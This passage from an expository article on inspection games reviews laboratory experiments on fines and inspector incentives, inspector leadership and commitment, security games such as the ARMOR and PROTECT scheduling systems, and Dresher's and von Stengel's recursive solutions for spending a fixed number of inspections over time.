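| Loss when caught rises from 6 to 12 | 25% | 12.5% |
| The same, and the inspector keeps the extra 6 | 25% | 7.1% |
| Bonus of 1 for inspected compliers, paid by the treasury | 36% | 12.5% |
| Bonus of 1 for inspected compliers, paid by the inspector | 36% | 22.2% |
| Treasury pays the inspector 6 for each catch | 40% | 7.1% |

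In this model, only a change to the inspector's payoffs can change the violation rate, so the model supports the policy in the last row. But under that policy the inspector would rather find violations than prevent them, because catching a violation earns 3 and leaving an honest inspectee unchecked earns nothing.

### Fines in the laboratory

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the prediction about fines in an experiment at the University of Leipzig, reported in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009). The experimenters divided 196 subjects into inspectees and inspectors. The subjects first earned money in a knowledge quiz, so that they had property of their own to lose. They then played 30 periods, and the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors for each period. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector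 watched one inspectee, and could pay 5 points to inspect and receive 10 for uncovering a theft.

A caught thief kept the 5 points and paid a fine of 6 in half the periods and 25 in the other half. The equilibrium theft rate is the inspection cost divided by the reward, 5/10, at both fines. The equilibrium inspection rate is the thief's gain divided by the fine, which is 5/6 (83%) at the low fine and 5/25 (20%) at the high one. Half the sessions began with the low fine and half with the high fine, so the experimenters could separate the effect of the fine from that of experience.

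Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give the rates for the same experiment. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the periods:

| | Predicted | Observed, low fine first | Observed, high fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, fine of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, fine of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
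| Inspections, fine of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, fine of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the fine was high, which the equilibrium predicts and a model with a passive inspector does not. But inspections fell by much less than predicted, and thefts fell as well. Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment*, estimated that the high fine reduced inspections by 15 percentage points, where the equilibrium predicts 63, and thefts by 21 points, where it predicts no change.

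The two errors are related. At the low fine, inspectors inspected too little, which made theft profitable, and the theft rate was above 50%. At the high fine, they inspected too much, which made theft unprofitable, and the theft rate was mostly below 50%. Subjects responded to one another, but too weakly. For instance, with a fine of 25 and an inspection rate of 35%, stealing lost an inspectee 3.75 points on average, yet at least a third of inspectees kept stealing.

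One explanation is that 15 periods at each fine may have given people too little time to adjust. Rauhut fitted a learning model called fictitious play and found that people learn only slowly in inspection games. In this model, each player assumes that opponents will keep choosing each action as often as they have so far, and picks the best reply. In the sessions that began with the low fine, the estimated theft rate rose by about 19 points over 15 periods. That would fit Tsebelis's account, in which violators return after a fine has risen, but the estimate covers both halves of those sessions and doesn't identify when theft rose.

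Rauhut and Junker tried another explanation, that people make errors. They simulated agents who play the same game, remember how often they have met inspections or thefts, and choose the action with the higher expected payoff given that record. When agents make no errors, theft and inspection rates swing widely, but their averages match the equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker then added noise in two places. In the bounded learning model, an agent estimates the inspection or theft rate by blending experience with a random number. In the bounded decision-making model, the agent blends the random number into the comparison of payoffs, and so sometimes chooses the worse option even with a correct estimate.

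In both models, noise restores some of the effect of fines on theft. Inspectors who make errors keep inspecting after a high fine has made theft rare, so inspections don't fall as far as they would without errors, and thieves who respond even roughly to that risk steal less. When the learning model is entirely noise, agents ignore each other and respond only to their own payoffs. The theft rate is then 83% at the low fine and 20% at the high one, much as in the economic theory of crime. The learning model did not reproduce the observed pairs of rates at any level of noise, but the decision-making model matched them well when noise made up about half of each decision.

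From this Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational, which reverses the usual view that irrationality weakens deterrence. Their reasoning is sound for the simulated agents but less secure for the human subjects. The predicted theft rate of 50% is also the rate that tossing a coin would produce, so the experiment is poorly suited to distinguishing equilibrium play from confusion. Rauhut and Junker also chose the noise level to fit the data, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise.

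The equilibrium predicted behavior better when experimenters changed the inspectors' incentives. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, used 200 subjects in a similar design. In theory, a larger reward for inspectors should reduce thefts and leave inspections unchanged. Thefts did fall, which is the more surprising half of the prediction because the thieves' own payoffs had not changed, but inspections also rose. Rauhut distinguishes a "strategic" effect, in which one player's incentives change the other's behavior, from an "own" effect, in which they change the player's own. The equilibrium contains only the strategic effect, but the subjects showed both. Both effects of larger inspector rewards reduce thefts, so this policy is safer than one that depends on people being perfectly strategic.

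A more recent experiment, *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), raises doubts about whether inspectors check less when fines go up. It put 675 subjects into groups of three for a single round. One member could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to charity. A second member, the enforcer, chose a probability of detection from 25% to 85% and paid more for higher probabilities. Depending on the treatment, the enforcer, the third member or the computer set a sanction of between 100 and 1,900 points. The potential taker saw the sanction but not the probability.

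When people set the sanctions, higher sanctions went with more detection. When the computer drew them at random, detection did not vary with the sanction. Tsebelis's argument requires detection to fall as sanctions rise, and neither result shows this. The evidence for the increase is thin, because only 27 of the 151 groups in the two treatments where people set the sanctions had one of 1,300 points or more, and only 4 had the maximum. Where the enforcer set both the sanction and the level of detection, strict people may also just have chosen high levels of both. The enforcers also earned nothing from detecting an offense, so they lacked the motive that makes the police in Tsebelis's argument check less when offenses become rare.

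Friehe and colleagues got more telling evidence by paying takers to guess the probability of detection at each sanction. About a third expected more detection at higher sanctions, another third expected less, and the rest saw no change or no clear pattern, so the average belief was flat. Higher sanctions reduced taking, as one would expect if people treat the chance of being caught as fixed. In a single round where they cannot observe enforcement, most people seem to commit the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

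### Repeated play with rewards and sanctions

Police and drivers, or employers and employees, meet more than once. William Bianco therefore objected, in the exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), that the game should be modeled as a repeated game. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) worked out what repetition could change and then ran an experiment.

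In their game an employee works or shirks and an employer inspects or does not. An inspected shirker automatically loses the wage. The employer's payoff comes first here:

| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | 30, 20 | 10, 15 |
| Employer does not inspect | 45, 20 | 5, 35 |

In a single round, the employer inspects with probability 3/4 and the employee shirks with probability 3/4. The employer earns 15 and the employee earns 20. If the employee always worked and the employer never inspected, the employer would earn much more and the employee would earn at least as much.

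Repetition alone cannot quite achieve this. An employee who always works earns 20 a round, the same as in the single-round equilibrium, so the employer cannot deter shirking by threatening to go back to that equilibrium. One possible compromise is that the employer never inspects and the employee shirks only at agreed intervals. If the players expect the game to go on long enough, the intervals can be long and the outcome nearly efficient.

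An employer who can impose sanctions can threaten to push the employee's earnings below 20. An employer who can give rewards can make cooperation worth more than 20, so the employee would give up the extra earnings by not cooperating. In a single round neither tool should matter, since a selfish employer who has already seen the employee's choice would not spend money on either.

Nosenzo and colleagues tested this with 178 subjects in 89 fixed pairs, who played at least 70 rounds. In the baseline treatment, the employer could only choose whether to inspect. In the other four treatments, the employer could also spend up to 5 points after each round, and each point spent took 3 points from the employee or gave the employee 3. Some employers could do this only after an inspection, and others could do it after any round.

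| Treatment | Inspections | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Single-round equilibrium | 75% | 75% |
| Baseline | 70% | 46% |
| Sanctions, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Sanctions at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Rewards, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Rewards at any time | 32% | 15% |

In the baseline, the equilibrium predicted the inspection rate well, and inspections settled at 75% in the last third of the experiment. But employees shirked far less than it predicted. They gave up little by working so much, because at an inspection rate of 70% shirking earned only 1 point more than working. Employers lost more by inspecting so often. At the observed rate of shirking, they earned about 21 points when they inspected and about 27 when they didn't, although an employer who stopped inspecting would presumably have seen more shirking.

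When employers had to inspect first, sanctions and rewards reduced shirking equally, but sanctions required fewer inspections. Rewards worked better when employers could give them freely. Sanctions benefited only the employer, while rewards divided the gains more evenly.

The round-by-round results may explain this. After an employer imposed the maximum sanction on a shirker, the employee shirked again in the next round between 29% and 52% of the time, about as often as after no sanction. After the maximum reward for work, the employee shirked in the next round at most 15% of the time, and only 2% of the time when the reward came without an inspection. When an employer withheld a reward from a working employee, the employee shirked in the next round 27% to 35% of the time. These figures don't prove that rewards caused the good behavior, because employees who were already cooperating may have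 had more generous employers. The comparison between treatments is stronger evidence because the experimenters assigned pairs to them at random.

The success of these rewards does not contradict the result that a bonus for compliers increases violations, because the bonuses are different. The bonus in the running example is automatic and makes each inspection of a complier more expensive. The employers here chose whether to pay, could base the payment on the whole history of the relationship, and gave the employee 3 points for every point they spent. They also always learned from their own payoffs whether the employee had worked, even without an inspection. An inspector who can discover a violation only by looking for it could not reward good behavior in this way, and would be closer to the employers in the treatment where rewards required an inspection. Those employers inspected 76% of the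 time, slightly more than in the baseline.

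## Announcing the inspection rate in advance

Tsebelis assumed that the police cannot hold themselves to an announced inspection rate, but Maschler, writing about arms control in 1966, assumed that the inspector can. Game theorists call this a leadership game or a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used the idea to study competing firms. The player who commits first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

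The inspector announces the probability of an inspection but keeps each decision secret. In von Stengel's version, a "roulette wheel" or similar device decides in each period whether to inspect. The inspectee can verify the odds but must act before learning the result. If the inspector announced the results in advance, the inspectee could safely violate in any period without an inspection.

Announcing the inspection rate makes no difference in a zero-sum game such as the even lottery over n sites, because the inspector's guarantee already holds against a violator who knows the odds. In the running example, the inspector gains from announcing the rate because both players prefer compliance to a caught violation.

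### Why the inspectee complies

In that example, if a violation goes uncaught, the inspectee gains 4 and the inspector loses 10. If it is caught, the inspectee loses 6 and the inspector loses 3. The inspector loses 1 when it inspects an inspectee who is complying. Suppose the inspector announces that it will inspect with probability q.

If q is below 0.4, the inspectee gains by violating, so it does, and the inspector loses 3q + 10(1 − q), which is more than 7.2. If q is above 0.4, the inspectee complies and the inspector loses only the cost of its visits, which is q. At exactly 0.4 the inspectee is indifferent, and the inspector loses 0.4 if the inspectee complies and 7.2 if it violates. The inspector therefore wants the lowest rate that produces compliance.

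It may seem that an indifferent inspectee could do anything at 40%. Suppose it violated one time in eight, as in the game without an announcement. The inspector would lose 1.25 and would do better to announce 41%, which makes a violation worth −0.1 and costs the inspector 0.41. But 41% cannot be the equilibrium announcement either, because 40.5% also produces compliance and costs less, and 40.25% costs less still. The only rate that the inspector cannot improve on is 40%, and only if the inspectee always complies there. So the leadership game has a single equilibrium, with inspections at 40% and no violations. (The equilibrium here is subgame perfect, meaning that the inspectee would also reply optimally to announcements that the inspector never makes.)

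Maschler simply assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose the reply that suits the inspector, and noted that without this assumption the inspector could still get as close to the same payoff as it liked. Von Stengel credits the equilibrium argument to 1991 work by Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir.

Von Stengel proves the result for every two-by-two game in which each player's best action depends on the other's in this circular way. In the notation used for fines, where g and f are the inspectee's gain and loss and u, h and c are the inspector's losses from an uncaught violation, a caught one and a visit to a complier, the inspector announces the deterrence threshold, q = g/(g + f), and loses cq. The proof needs one more condition, which is that at this rate the inspector loses less when the inspectee complies than when it violates:

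cq < hq + u(1 − q).

The inspection rate is 40% with or without an announcement. Without one, the inspector's expected loss is 0.4 seven times in eight and 7.2 the remaining time, which averages 1.25. Announcing the rate removes the 7.2 case, leaving an expected loss of 0.4. The inspectee earns 0 on average either way, so the announcement helps the inspector without making the inspectee worse off.

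The inspector also needs to know very little about its own losses to choose the rate, only that it prefers compliance. In Ferguson and Melolidakis's summary of Maschler's solution, both players choose the strategies that would be optimal in a zero-sum game based on the inspectee's payoffs.

### What a higher fine buys

When the inspector could not commit to an inspection rate, raising the inspectee's loss when caught from 6 to 12 cut inspections to 25% but left the inspector no better off. An inspector who can commit announces the same 25% and loses 0.25 instead of 0.4.

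Under commitment the violation rate is zero before and after the change, so the fine still has no effect on violations. But it now lets a smaller inspectorate achieve the same compliance, which is what supporters of the fine usually want. If a violator loses 36 when caught, visits on one occasion in ten would be enough.

### An inspector who profits from violations

The extra condition fails if the inspector prefers catching violators to having no violations. Suppose a private contractor pays 1 for each visit, receives 6 for each catch, and bears none of the damage from violations. If it announces any rate above 40%, the inspectee complies and the contractor loses money. If it announces a rate just below 40%, the inspectee violates every time and the contractor earns nearly 2 per occasion. The tie-breaking argument is therefore reversed, and at exactly 40% the inspectee must violate in equilibrium,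 because otherwise the contractor would announce a slightly lower rate.

Without commitment, the same contractor would earn nothing on average. Its ability to commit raises the violation rate it faces from one in six to 100%.

A bonus can also turn an ordinary inspector into something like this contractor. Suppose the inspector in the running example still bears the usual damage but receives a treasury bonus for each catch. Up to a bonus of 17, it still prefers compliance. At 18, a violation that it inspects 40% of the time gives it an average payoff of 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 0, which is better than the −0.4 it gets from a complier, so it announces a rate that leads to violations. Without commitment, the same bonus would have cut violations from 12.5% to 3.8%. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) found a similar effect in a variant of the inspection game with the inspector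 as leader, where stronger incentives to enforce the law made infractions more frequent.

### Whether the inspectee can believe the announcement

Once everyone complies, each visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the inspector is tempted to skip it. An inspectee who expects this will not comply, and the game is the same as if nothing had been announced. Von Stengel states that the result requires commitment power, and suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspections and provide a public randomizing device.

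The device's result must stay hidden until the inspectee has acted, but the inspectee must be able to check it later. The inspector can draw the schedule in advance and leave it sealed with a third party, who opens each entry after the period has passed, so that any skipped visit is visible. If inspectees never believe the inspector again after a skipped visit, the inspector saves 1 now and loses an extra 0.85 in every later period. It will keep to the schedule as long as it values each period at more than about 54% of the one before.

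Without such a device, the inspectee sees only the visits and cannot tell a skipped visit from a spin of the wheel that called for none. It can still compare the record with the announced rate, but it needs many occasions to detect a difference. If the inspector announces 40% and secretly inspects at 20%, the gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, after about 24 occasions. If the inspector announces 10% and inspects at 5%, this takes about 144 occasions, or twelve years at one occasion a month. Heavy fines make low rates sufficient, so they also make it harder to notice when the inspector cheats.

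The inspector may not need to announce an exact rate. A law requiring it to inspect at least 41% of the time would have the same effect as announcing 41%, because the inspectee would comply and the inspector would do no more than the minimum. A legal minimum of 30% would change nothing, since the inspector already inspects 40% of the time without it. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* examines partial commitment more generally, where a leader can commit only to sets of actions. If the sets are adjoining ranges, the leader's payoff stays between what it would get with full commitment and with none. With more complicated sets, the leader can do worse than its worst outcome without commitment.

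An inspector can also announce the wrong rate. If the inspectee's gain from an uncaught violation is 5 instead of 4, the true threshold is 45%. An inspector who announces 40% will then certainly face a violation and lose 7.2, while one who announces 50% will lose only 0.5. Because announcing too low a rate is so much worse than announcing too high a rate, there is good reason to leave a margin above the estimated threshold.

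The same reasoning applies when inspectees differ and the inspector cannot tell them apart, which game theorists call incomplete information. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir analysed leadership in this setting in 1991. Suppose most inspectees gain 4 from an uncaught violation but a few gain 9, so that the few need a rate of 60% to deter them. If the inspector announces 40%, it loses 0.4 on each ordinary inspectee and 7.2 on each of the others. If it announces 60%, it loses 0.6 on every inspectee. The higher rate is better if more than about 3% of inspectees are of the second kind. An inspector who does not know these numbers has to learn them from how inspectees respond.

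*Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) studies an inspector who searches many locations for hidden illegal items when neither side knows exactly what resources the other has.

Inspector leadership also applies when the inspector's tests sometimes accuse inspectees who comply. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that the inspector tells the inspectee its procedures, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the inspectee still complies.

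### When leading helps in general

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) compares leading with simultaneous play in all two-player games with finitely many actions. In most of these games, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy has a single equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In special cases with ties that the leader cannot break, the leader has a range of equilibrium payoffs, and that range as a whole is at least as good as the set of equilibrium payoffs from simultaneous play.

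The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player its own part, and neither player wants to depart from it. Each instruction to the follower implies certain probabilities for the leader's actions, and the instructed action is a best reply to those probabilities. The leader's overall payoff is an average over the follower's possible instructions, so at least one instruction gives the leader that average or more. The leader can announce the probabilities implied by that instruction, without using a mediator. If the follower is indifferent, the leader can usually adjust the probabilities slightly to make the desired reply strictly best.

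This guarantee compares committing first with moving at the same time, but an inspector can sometimes wait and respond to the violations it sees. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, let an enforcer choose between committing first and waiting, and conclude that committing is not always better. In the running example, an inspector who could see what the inspectee had done before deciding whether to visit would lose nothing, because the inspectee would know that a violation always brought a visit and would comply. But an inspector who can see violations without visiting hardly needs inspections, so this option matters most where an easily obtained signal, such as pollution readings downstream, shows the level of violations before the visits.

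The guarantee also depends on having only two players. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. Finding the best announcement can also become much harder. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* analyzes games in which a player's cost depends on how many others choose the same resource. When followers in these games break ties in the leader's favor, no fast algorithm can even approximate the best commitment in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

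### Security games

A security game is a leadership game with many targets. A defender with a few guards or patrols chooses the probability of protecting each target, and an attacker studies the defenses and then picks a target. The attacker can learn these probabilities even if the defender never announces them. For example, a terrorist group that watches an airport for months can learn how often police check each entrance, so the defender plans as if it has.

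In the example with four sites worth 10, 5, 2 and 1 to a violator, the inspector had one check and lost whatever the violator gained. The inspector checked the first site with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and the violator gained 3.33 on average at either. Suppose instead that the inspector loses 20 from an undetected violation at the first site. If the players choose simultaneously, the inspector's probabilities stay the same, the violator picks the first site one time in five, and the inspector loses 4 on average. An inspector who announces the probabilities first can shift a tiny amount of checking from the second site to the first, which makes the second site more attractive. The violator then always goes there, and the inspector loses only about 3.33 on average.

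To find the best plan in general, the defender first finds, for each target, the plan with the smallest loss among those that would lead the attacker to choose that target. It then picks the plan with the smallest loss overall. In the example, the smallest loss is 6.67 if the violator is to choose the first site and 3.33 if the second. No plan with one check would lead the violator to choose either of the others. Finding the best plan for each target is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, although the number of possible schedules can be enormous when patrols follow routes.

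Most security games assume that an attack will happen and model only where. They therefore measure how well a plan limits the damage from a determined attacker, and leave out the deterrence that makes commitment so valuable in the two-by-two game.

### Los Angeles airport and the Coast Guard

*Leadership in singleton congestion games* refers to "many successful real-world applications" of these ideas in security. Two of the best known came from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California.

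Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using the first, a program called ARMOR, in 2007. It scheduled the times and locations of vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and of dog patrols in the terminals. Security staff estimated how much an attack on each target would be worth to an attacker and how much it would harm the defenders. The program calculated the best commitment against several possible types of attacker and drew schedules at random from it.

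The U.S. Coast Guard began using the second, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston in 2011, and later used it in New York. A patrol boat passes several targets in one trip, so PROTECT assigned probabilities to whole routes. It also assumed that the attacker picks better targets more often but sometimes picks worse ones, instead of always picking the best. This makes the plan less fragile, because a small error in the estimated payoffs shifts the predicted attacks slightly instead of moving them all to another target.

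Success could not be measured by a drop in attacks, because attacks were too rare. If a port could expect one attack every twenty years and a new schedule halved that rate, the chance of five years without an attack would rise only from 78% to 88%. Five such years would therefore be almost no evidence that the schedule worked.

The developers and their partners used the model to compare ARMOR's schedules with simpler ones, such as uniform random schedules. This comparison is useful for checking the software, but it assumes the payoffs and attacker behavior that a skeptic would question. They also pointed to arrests at the airport checkpoints, some for weapons or drugs. Arrests are hard to interpret, because better-placed checkpoints would catch more offenders while effective deterrence would leave fewer to catch. Most of the people arrested were also not the attack planners the model describes,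 and many probably did not know the checkpoint schedule.

The evidence from Boston is more relevant. Before PROTECT, patrols followed a recognizable pattern across the days of the week, and that pattern largely disappeared afterwards. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of attackers judged the port better protected than before, although the number of boats had not increased. This is good evidence that the new schedule was harder to predict. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, because the assessors were colleagues of the people they assessed and there was no comparison port that kept its old schedule.

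None of these comparisons separates the benefit of randomizing from the benefit of using the game's probabilities. A port that switched from a predictable routine to choosing patrol routes by plain lottery might have improved nearly as much. Someone could test this by using a plain lottery in some weeks and the game's probabilities in others, and having a mock attack team choose targets each week without knowing which method is in use.

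## Spending a fixed number of inspections over time

An inspector who announces a 40% inspection rate must be able to visit on any occasion, but many inspectors have a fixed number of visits for a year or for the life of an agreement. An inspectee who sees each visit can count how many remain. Using the visits early leaves the inspectee free to violate for the rest of the year, but saving them leaves the early months unguarded. Dresher studied this problem for arms control.

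### Dresher's game

The inspector can inspect in m of n periods, where m is smaller than n. The inspectee intends at most one violation. In each period the two players choose at the same time, and the inspectee then sees whether the inspector came. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period but cannot reveal an earlier one. The inspectee's payoff is 1 for an uncaught violation, −b for a caught one (b is the penalty factor), and 0 for complying throughout. The game is zero-sum for now, so the inspector's payoffs are −1, b and 0.

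Let v(n, m) be the value of the game to the inspector. If no inspections remain, the inspectee violates safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. If the inspector can inspect in every remaining period, the inspectee complies, so v(n, n) = 0. In all other cases, the first period is a two-by-two game with these payoffs to the inspector:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n − 1, m − 1) | b |
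| Inspector does not inspect | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The two cells on the left are the values of games with one fewer period. This makes the game recursive, so one can solve it by starting with the smallest games and working up.

Suppose there are three periods, one inspection and b = 1. We first solve the case where two periods remain and the inspection is unused. If the inspector inspects and the inspectee complies, the inspectee can violate freely in the last period, so the inspector's payoff is −1. The payoff is 1 if the inspector catches a violation, 0 if there is neither an inspection nor a violation, and −1 if a violation goes uninspected. If the inspector inspects with probability p, the expected payoff is −p against compliance and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against a violation. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the value is −1/3.

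With three periods remaining, the only change is that if the inspector does not inspect and the other player complies, they go on to play the game just solved, which is worth −1/3. The expected payoff is −p − (1 − p)/3 against compliance and 2p − 1 against a violation. These are equal at p = 1/4, so the game's value is −1/2.

The inspector therefore inspects in period 1 with probability 1/4. If that does not happen, it inspects in period 2 with probability 1/3, which makes the overall chance of an inspection in period 2 also 1/4. The remaining 1/2 falls on period 3. Against this schedule, three quite different plans earn the inspectee the same amount:

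| Inspection falls in | Probability | Violate in period 1 | Violate in period 2 | Wait for the inspection, then violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1/4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 2 | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Period 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last plan carries no risk, which is why period 3 gets twice the weight of the others. If the inspector chose evenly among the three periods, the inspectee could wait for the inspection and then violate safely two times in three. An inspection in period 3 never catches an inspectee who plays well, because by then the inspectee knows it is coming, but it leaves a patient inspectee no safe period at the end. In this example, an inspectee who could not see the inspections would earn only 1/3. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives a general formula for the advantage of seeing them.

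### A weighted Pascal's triangle

Von Stengel solved a more general game in which the inspectee intends k violations, at most one per period, and may gain a different amount from each. The reward is r_k for the first successful violation, r_{k−1} for the second and so on down to r_1 for the last, so the subscript counts the violations still to come. A catch ends the game and costs the inspectee b times the reward it was trying to get, but it keeps its earlier rewards. The solution uses two sums, in which C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n:

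s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) b^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to m

t(n, m, k) = Σ r_{k+1−i} C(n − i, m), summed over i from 1 to k

The value of the game to the inspector is −t(n, m, k)/s(n, m), and the inspector inspects in the first period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m). After each period, the inspector applies the same probability formula to the updated values of n and m.

Suppose the inspector has three inspections for twelve months, the inspectee intends one violation worth 1, and b = 1. Then s(12, 3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 and t = C(11, 3) = 165, so the value is −165/299, or about −0.55. The inspector inspects in the first month with probability 67/299, or about 22%. If b = 0, so that a caught violator loses only the chance to succeed, the first-month probability is 1/4, the value is −3/4, and the inspector's best plan is the even lottery.

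The formula for s looks less mysterious as a version of Pascal's triangle, the table in which each number is the sum of two numbers in the row above. The same rule holds here:

s(n, m) = s(n − 1, m − 1) + s(n − 1, m).

The first term belongs to the game that follows an inspection and the second to the game that follows a period without one. The inspection probability is the first term's share of the total. Only the right-hand edge differs from the ordinary triangle, where it consists of ones. Here it consists of powers of 1 + b. For b = 1 the triangle begins like this:

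| Periods remaining | No inspections | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | | |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 16 |

With three periods and one inspection, the entry is 4 = 1 + 3, so the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If it does not, two periods remain, the entry is 3 = 1 + 2, and it inspects in the second period with probability 1/3, as in the calculation by hand.

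The inspector can also use the triangle to choose the whole schedule at random at the start. The inspector lists every schedule and gives each a weight of (1 + b)^j, where j is the number of inspections in the unbroken run that ends in the last period. A schedule that leaves the last period free has j = 0 and a weight of 1. The inspector then draws one schedule with probability proportional to its weight. With three inspections in twelve months and b = 1, 165 schedules leave the last month free, 45 end with a single inspection, 9 with a run of two, and 1 with a run of three. The weights add up to 165 + 90 + 36 + 8 = 299.

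An inspectee who waits until the inspections have run out and then violates succeeds exactly when the last month is free, which happens with probability 165/299. No other plan does better, so this is also the value of the game to the inspectee. If it intends several violations, the i-th succeeds when the last i months are free. C(n − i, m) schedules meet that condition, which gives the 165 when i = 1.

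The penalty factor affects how long the inspector should hold inspections back:

| Inspections in 12 months | Chance of inspecting in month 1, b = 0 | Inspectee's expected gain, b = 0 | Chance of inspecting in month 1, b = 1 | Inspectee's expected gain, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.92 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 22% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.18 |
| 9 | 75% | 0.25 | 49% | 0.01 |

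When b = 1, the inspectee loses as much from being caught as it gains from a successful violation, so a 50% risk of inspection is enough to deter it. An inspector with nine inspections for twelve months therefore still skips the first month about half the time, because a higher risk would waste inspections that could be saved for later. When b = 9, an inspector with only three inspections for the twelve months uses one in the first month 9% of the time and still has one for the last month 93% of the time. The inspectee's expected gain is then 0.07.

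The recursion greatly reduces the computation. With 100 periods and 10 inspections there are trillions of schedules, but the triangle needs only about a thousand entries, because the inspector's position depends on how many periods and inspections remain, not on when earlier inspections took place. Von Stengel points out that no position repeats, since the number of remaining periods falls at every step. Recursive games in general, though, can return to the same position many times.

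### Violations the inspector has not seen

The recursive method makes an unrealistic assumption. After a period without an inspection, play continues in one of two games, depending on whether the inspectee violated. Solving each game separately assumes that the inspector knows which one it is in, but an inspector who did not inspect usually cannot tell.

In Dresher's game, the inspector doesn't need to know whether the violation has already succeeded. Once it has, nothing the inspector does matters, so the inspector can always act as though the violation were still to come. Dresher also solved the game in which the inspectee violates as often as it can, and there too the inspector doesn't need to know about past successes. He published the values of both games but not the inspection probabilities, which are the same in both. He would probably have noticed this if he had worked them out.

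Von Stengel proved that the same probabilities are optimal for every number of intended violations between these extremes. The inspection probability depends only on s, and the number of violations and their rewards appear only in t. The inspector can therefore follow one plan without knowing how many violations it has missed, how many more the inspectee intends, or what they are worth.

For example, if the inspectee in the three-period game intends two violations worth 1 each, the value falls from −1/2 to −3/4, and the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 5/12 instead of 1/4. The inspector still inspects in the three periods with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

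The inspector's ignorance does give the inspectee some extra freedom. If there was no inspection in period 1, the inspector is indifferent in period 2 when the overall chance of a violation in that period is 1/3. The inspectee can produce this chance by violating with probability 4/7 if it complied in period 1 and never if it violated. It can also do so by complying if it complied in period 1 and violating with probability 4/5 if it violated. The inspector cannot tell these patterns apart, and the inspectee earns the same from both.

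Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason for the result and concluded that the algebra was still the best explanation, but counting schedules helps. An inspectee deciding whether to use its next violation now or hold it back weighs a reward against a penalty. Both are proportional to r, so the size of r cancels out. The inspectee's later violations are worth the same either way. If it violates now and saves the second violation for the end, the second succeeds only when the first and last periods are both free. If it saves both, the second succeeds only when the last two periods are free. The same number of schedules meet each condition, and all schedules have the same weight.

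Von Stengel showed that this argument works only if the penalty is proportional to the reward. His result assumes that every successful violation brings a positive reward and that the inspectee's payoff depends only on how many violations succeed and whether the inspector ever catches one. The inspection probability is then independent of the number of violations if and only if the penalty for each caught violation is the same multiple b of the reward it would have brought, with b greater than −1.

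The need for this condition is clearest when two periods and one inspection remain. If the next violation is worth r to the inspectee and the penalty for being caught is f, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability r/(2r + f). Suppose an inspectee is stealing nuclear material, and the first theft is worth 1 while the second completes a bomb and is worth 10. If the penalty is 5 for either theft, the inspector should inspect with probability 1/7 if the first theft has not yet happened and 2/5 if it has. An inspector who does not know whether it has happened cannot tell which probability to use. If the penalty is instead 5 for the first theft and 50 for the second, the right probability is 1/7 in both cases.

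Real penalties often break the rule. A flat fine breaks it unless all violations are worth the same, and a court breaks it by making a violator repay earlier gains. If each violation is worth 1 and the penalty for getting caught is 1 plus the repayment of any earlier gains, then with two periods and one inspection remaining, the optimal probability of inspecting now is 1/3 against an inspectee who has not yet violated and 1/4 against one who has violated once. In such cases the solution for an informed inspector no longer gives a plan for an uninformed one. In 1991 Michael Maschler asked von Stengel whether the informed solution could help to find such a plan, and von Stengel still listed this as an open question 25 years later.

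Where the condition holds, the formula covers cases where single violations are worth little. Suppose the inspectee needs three successful thefts to build a bomb, and the first two are worth nothing on their own. With three inspections in twelve months and b = 1, the inspectee's expected payoff is C(9, 3)/299, or 0.28, about half of what it could expect if one theft were enough. The inspector's schedule is the same in both cases, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many thefts a bomb requires.

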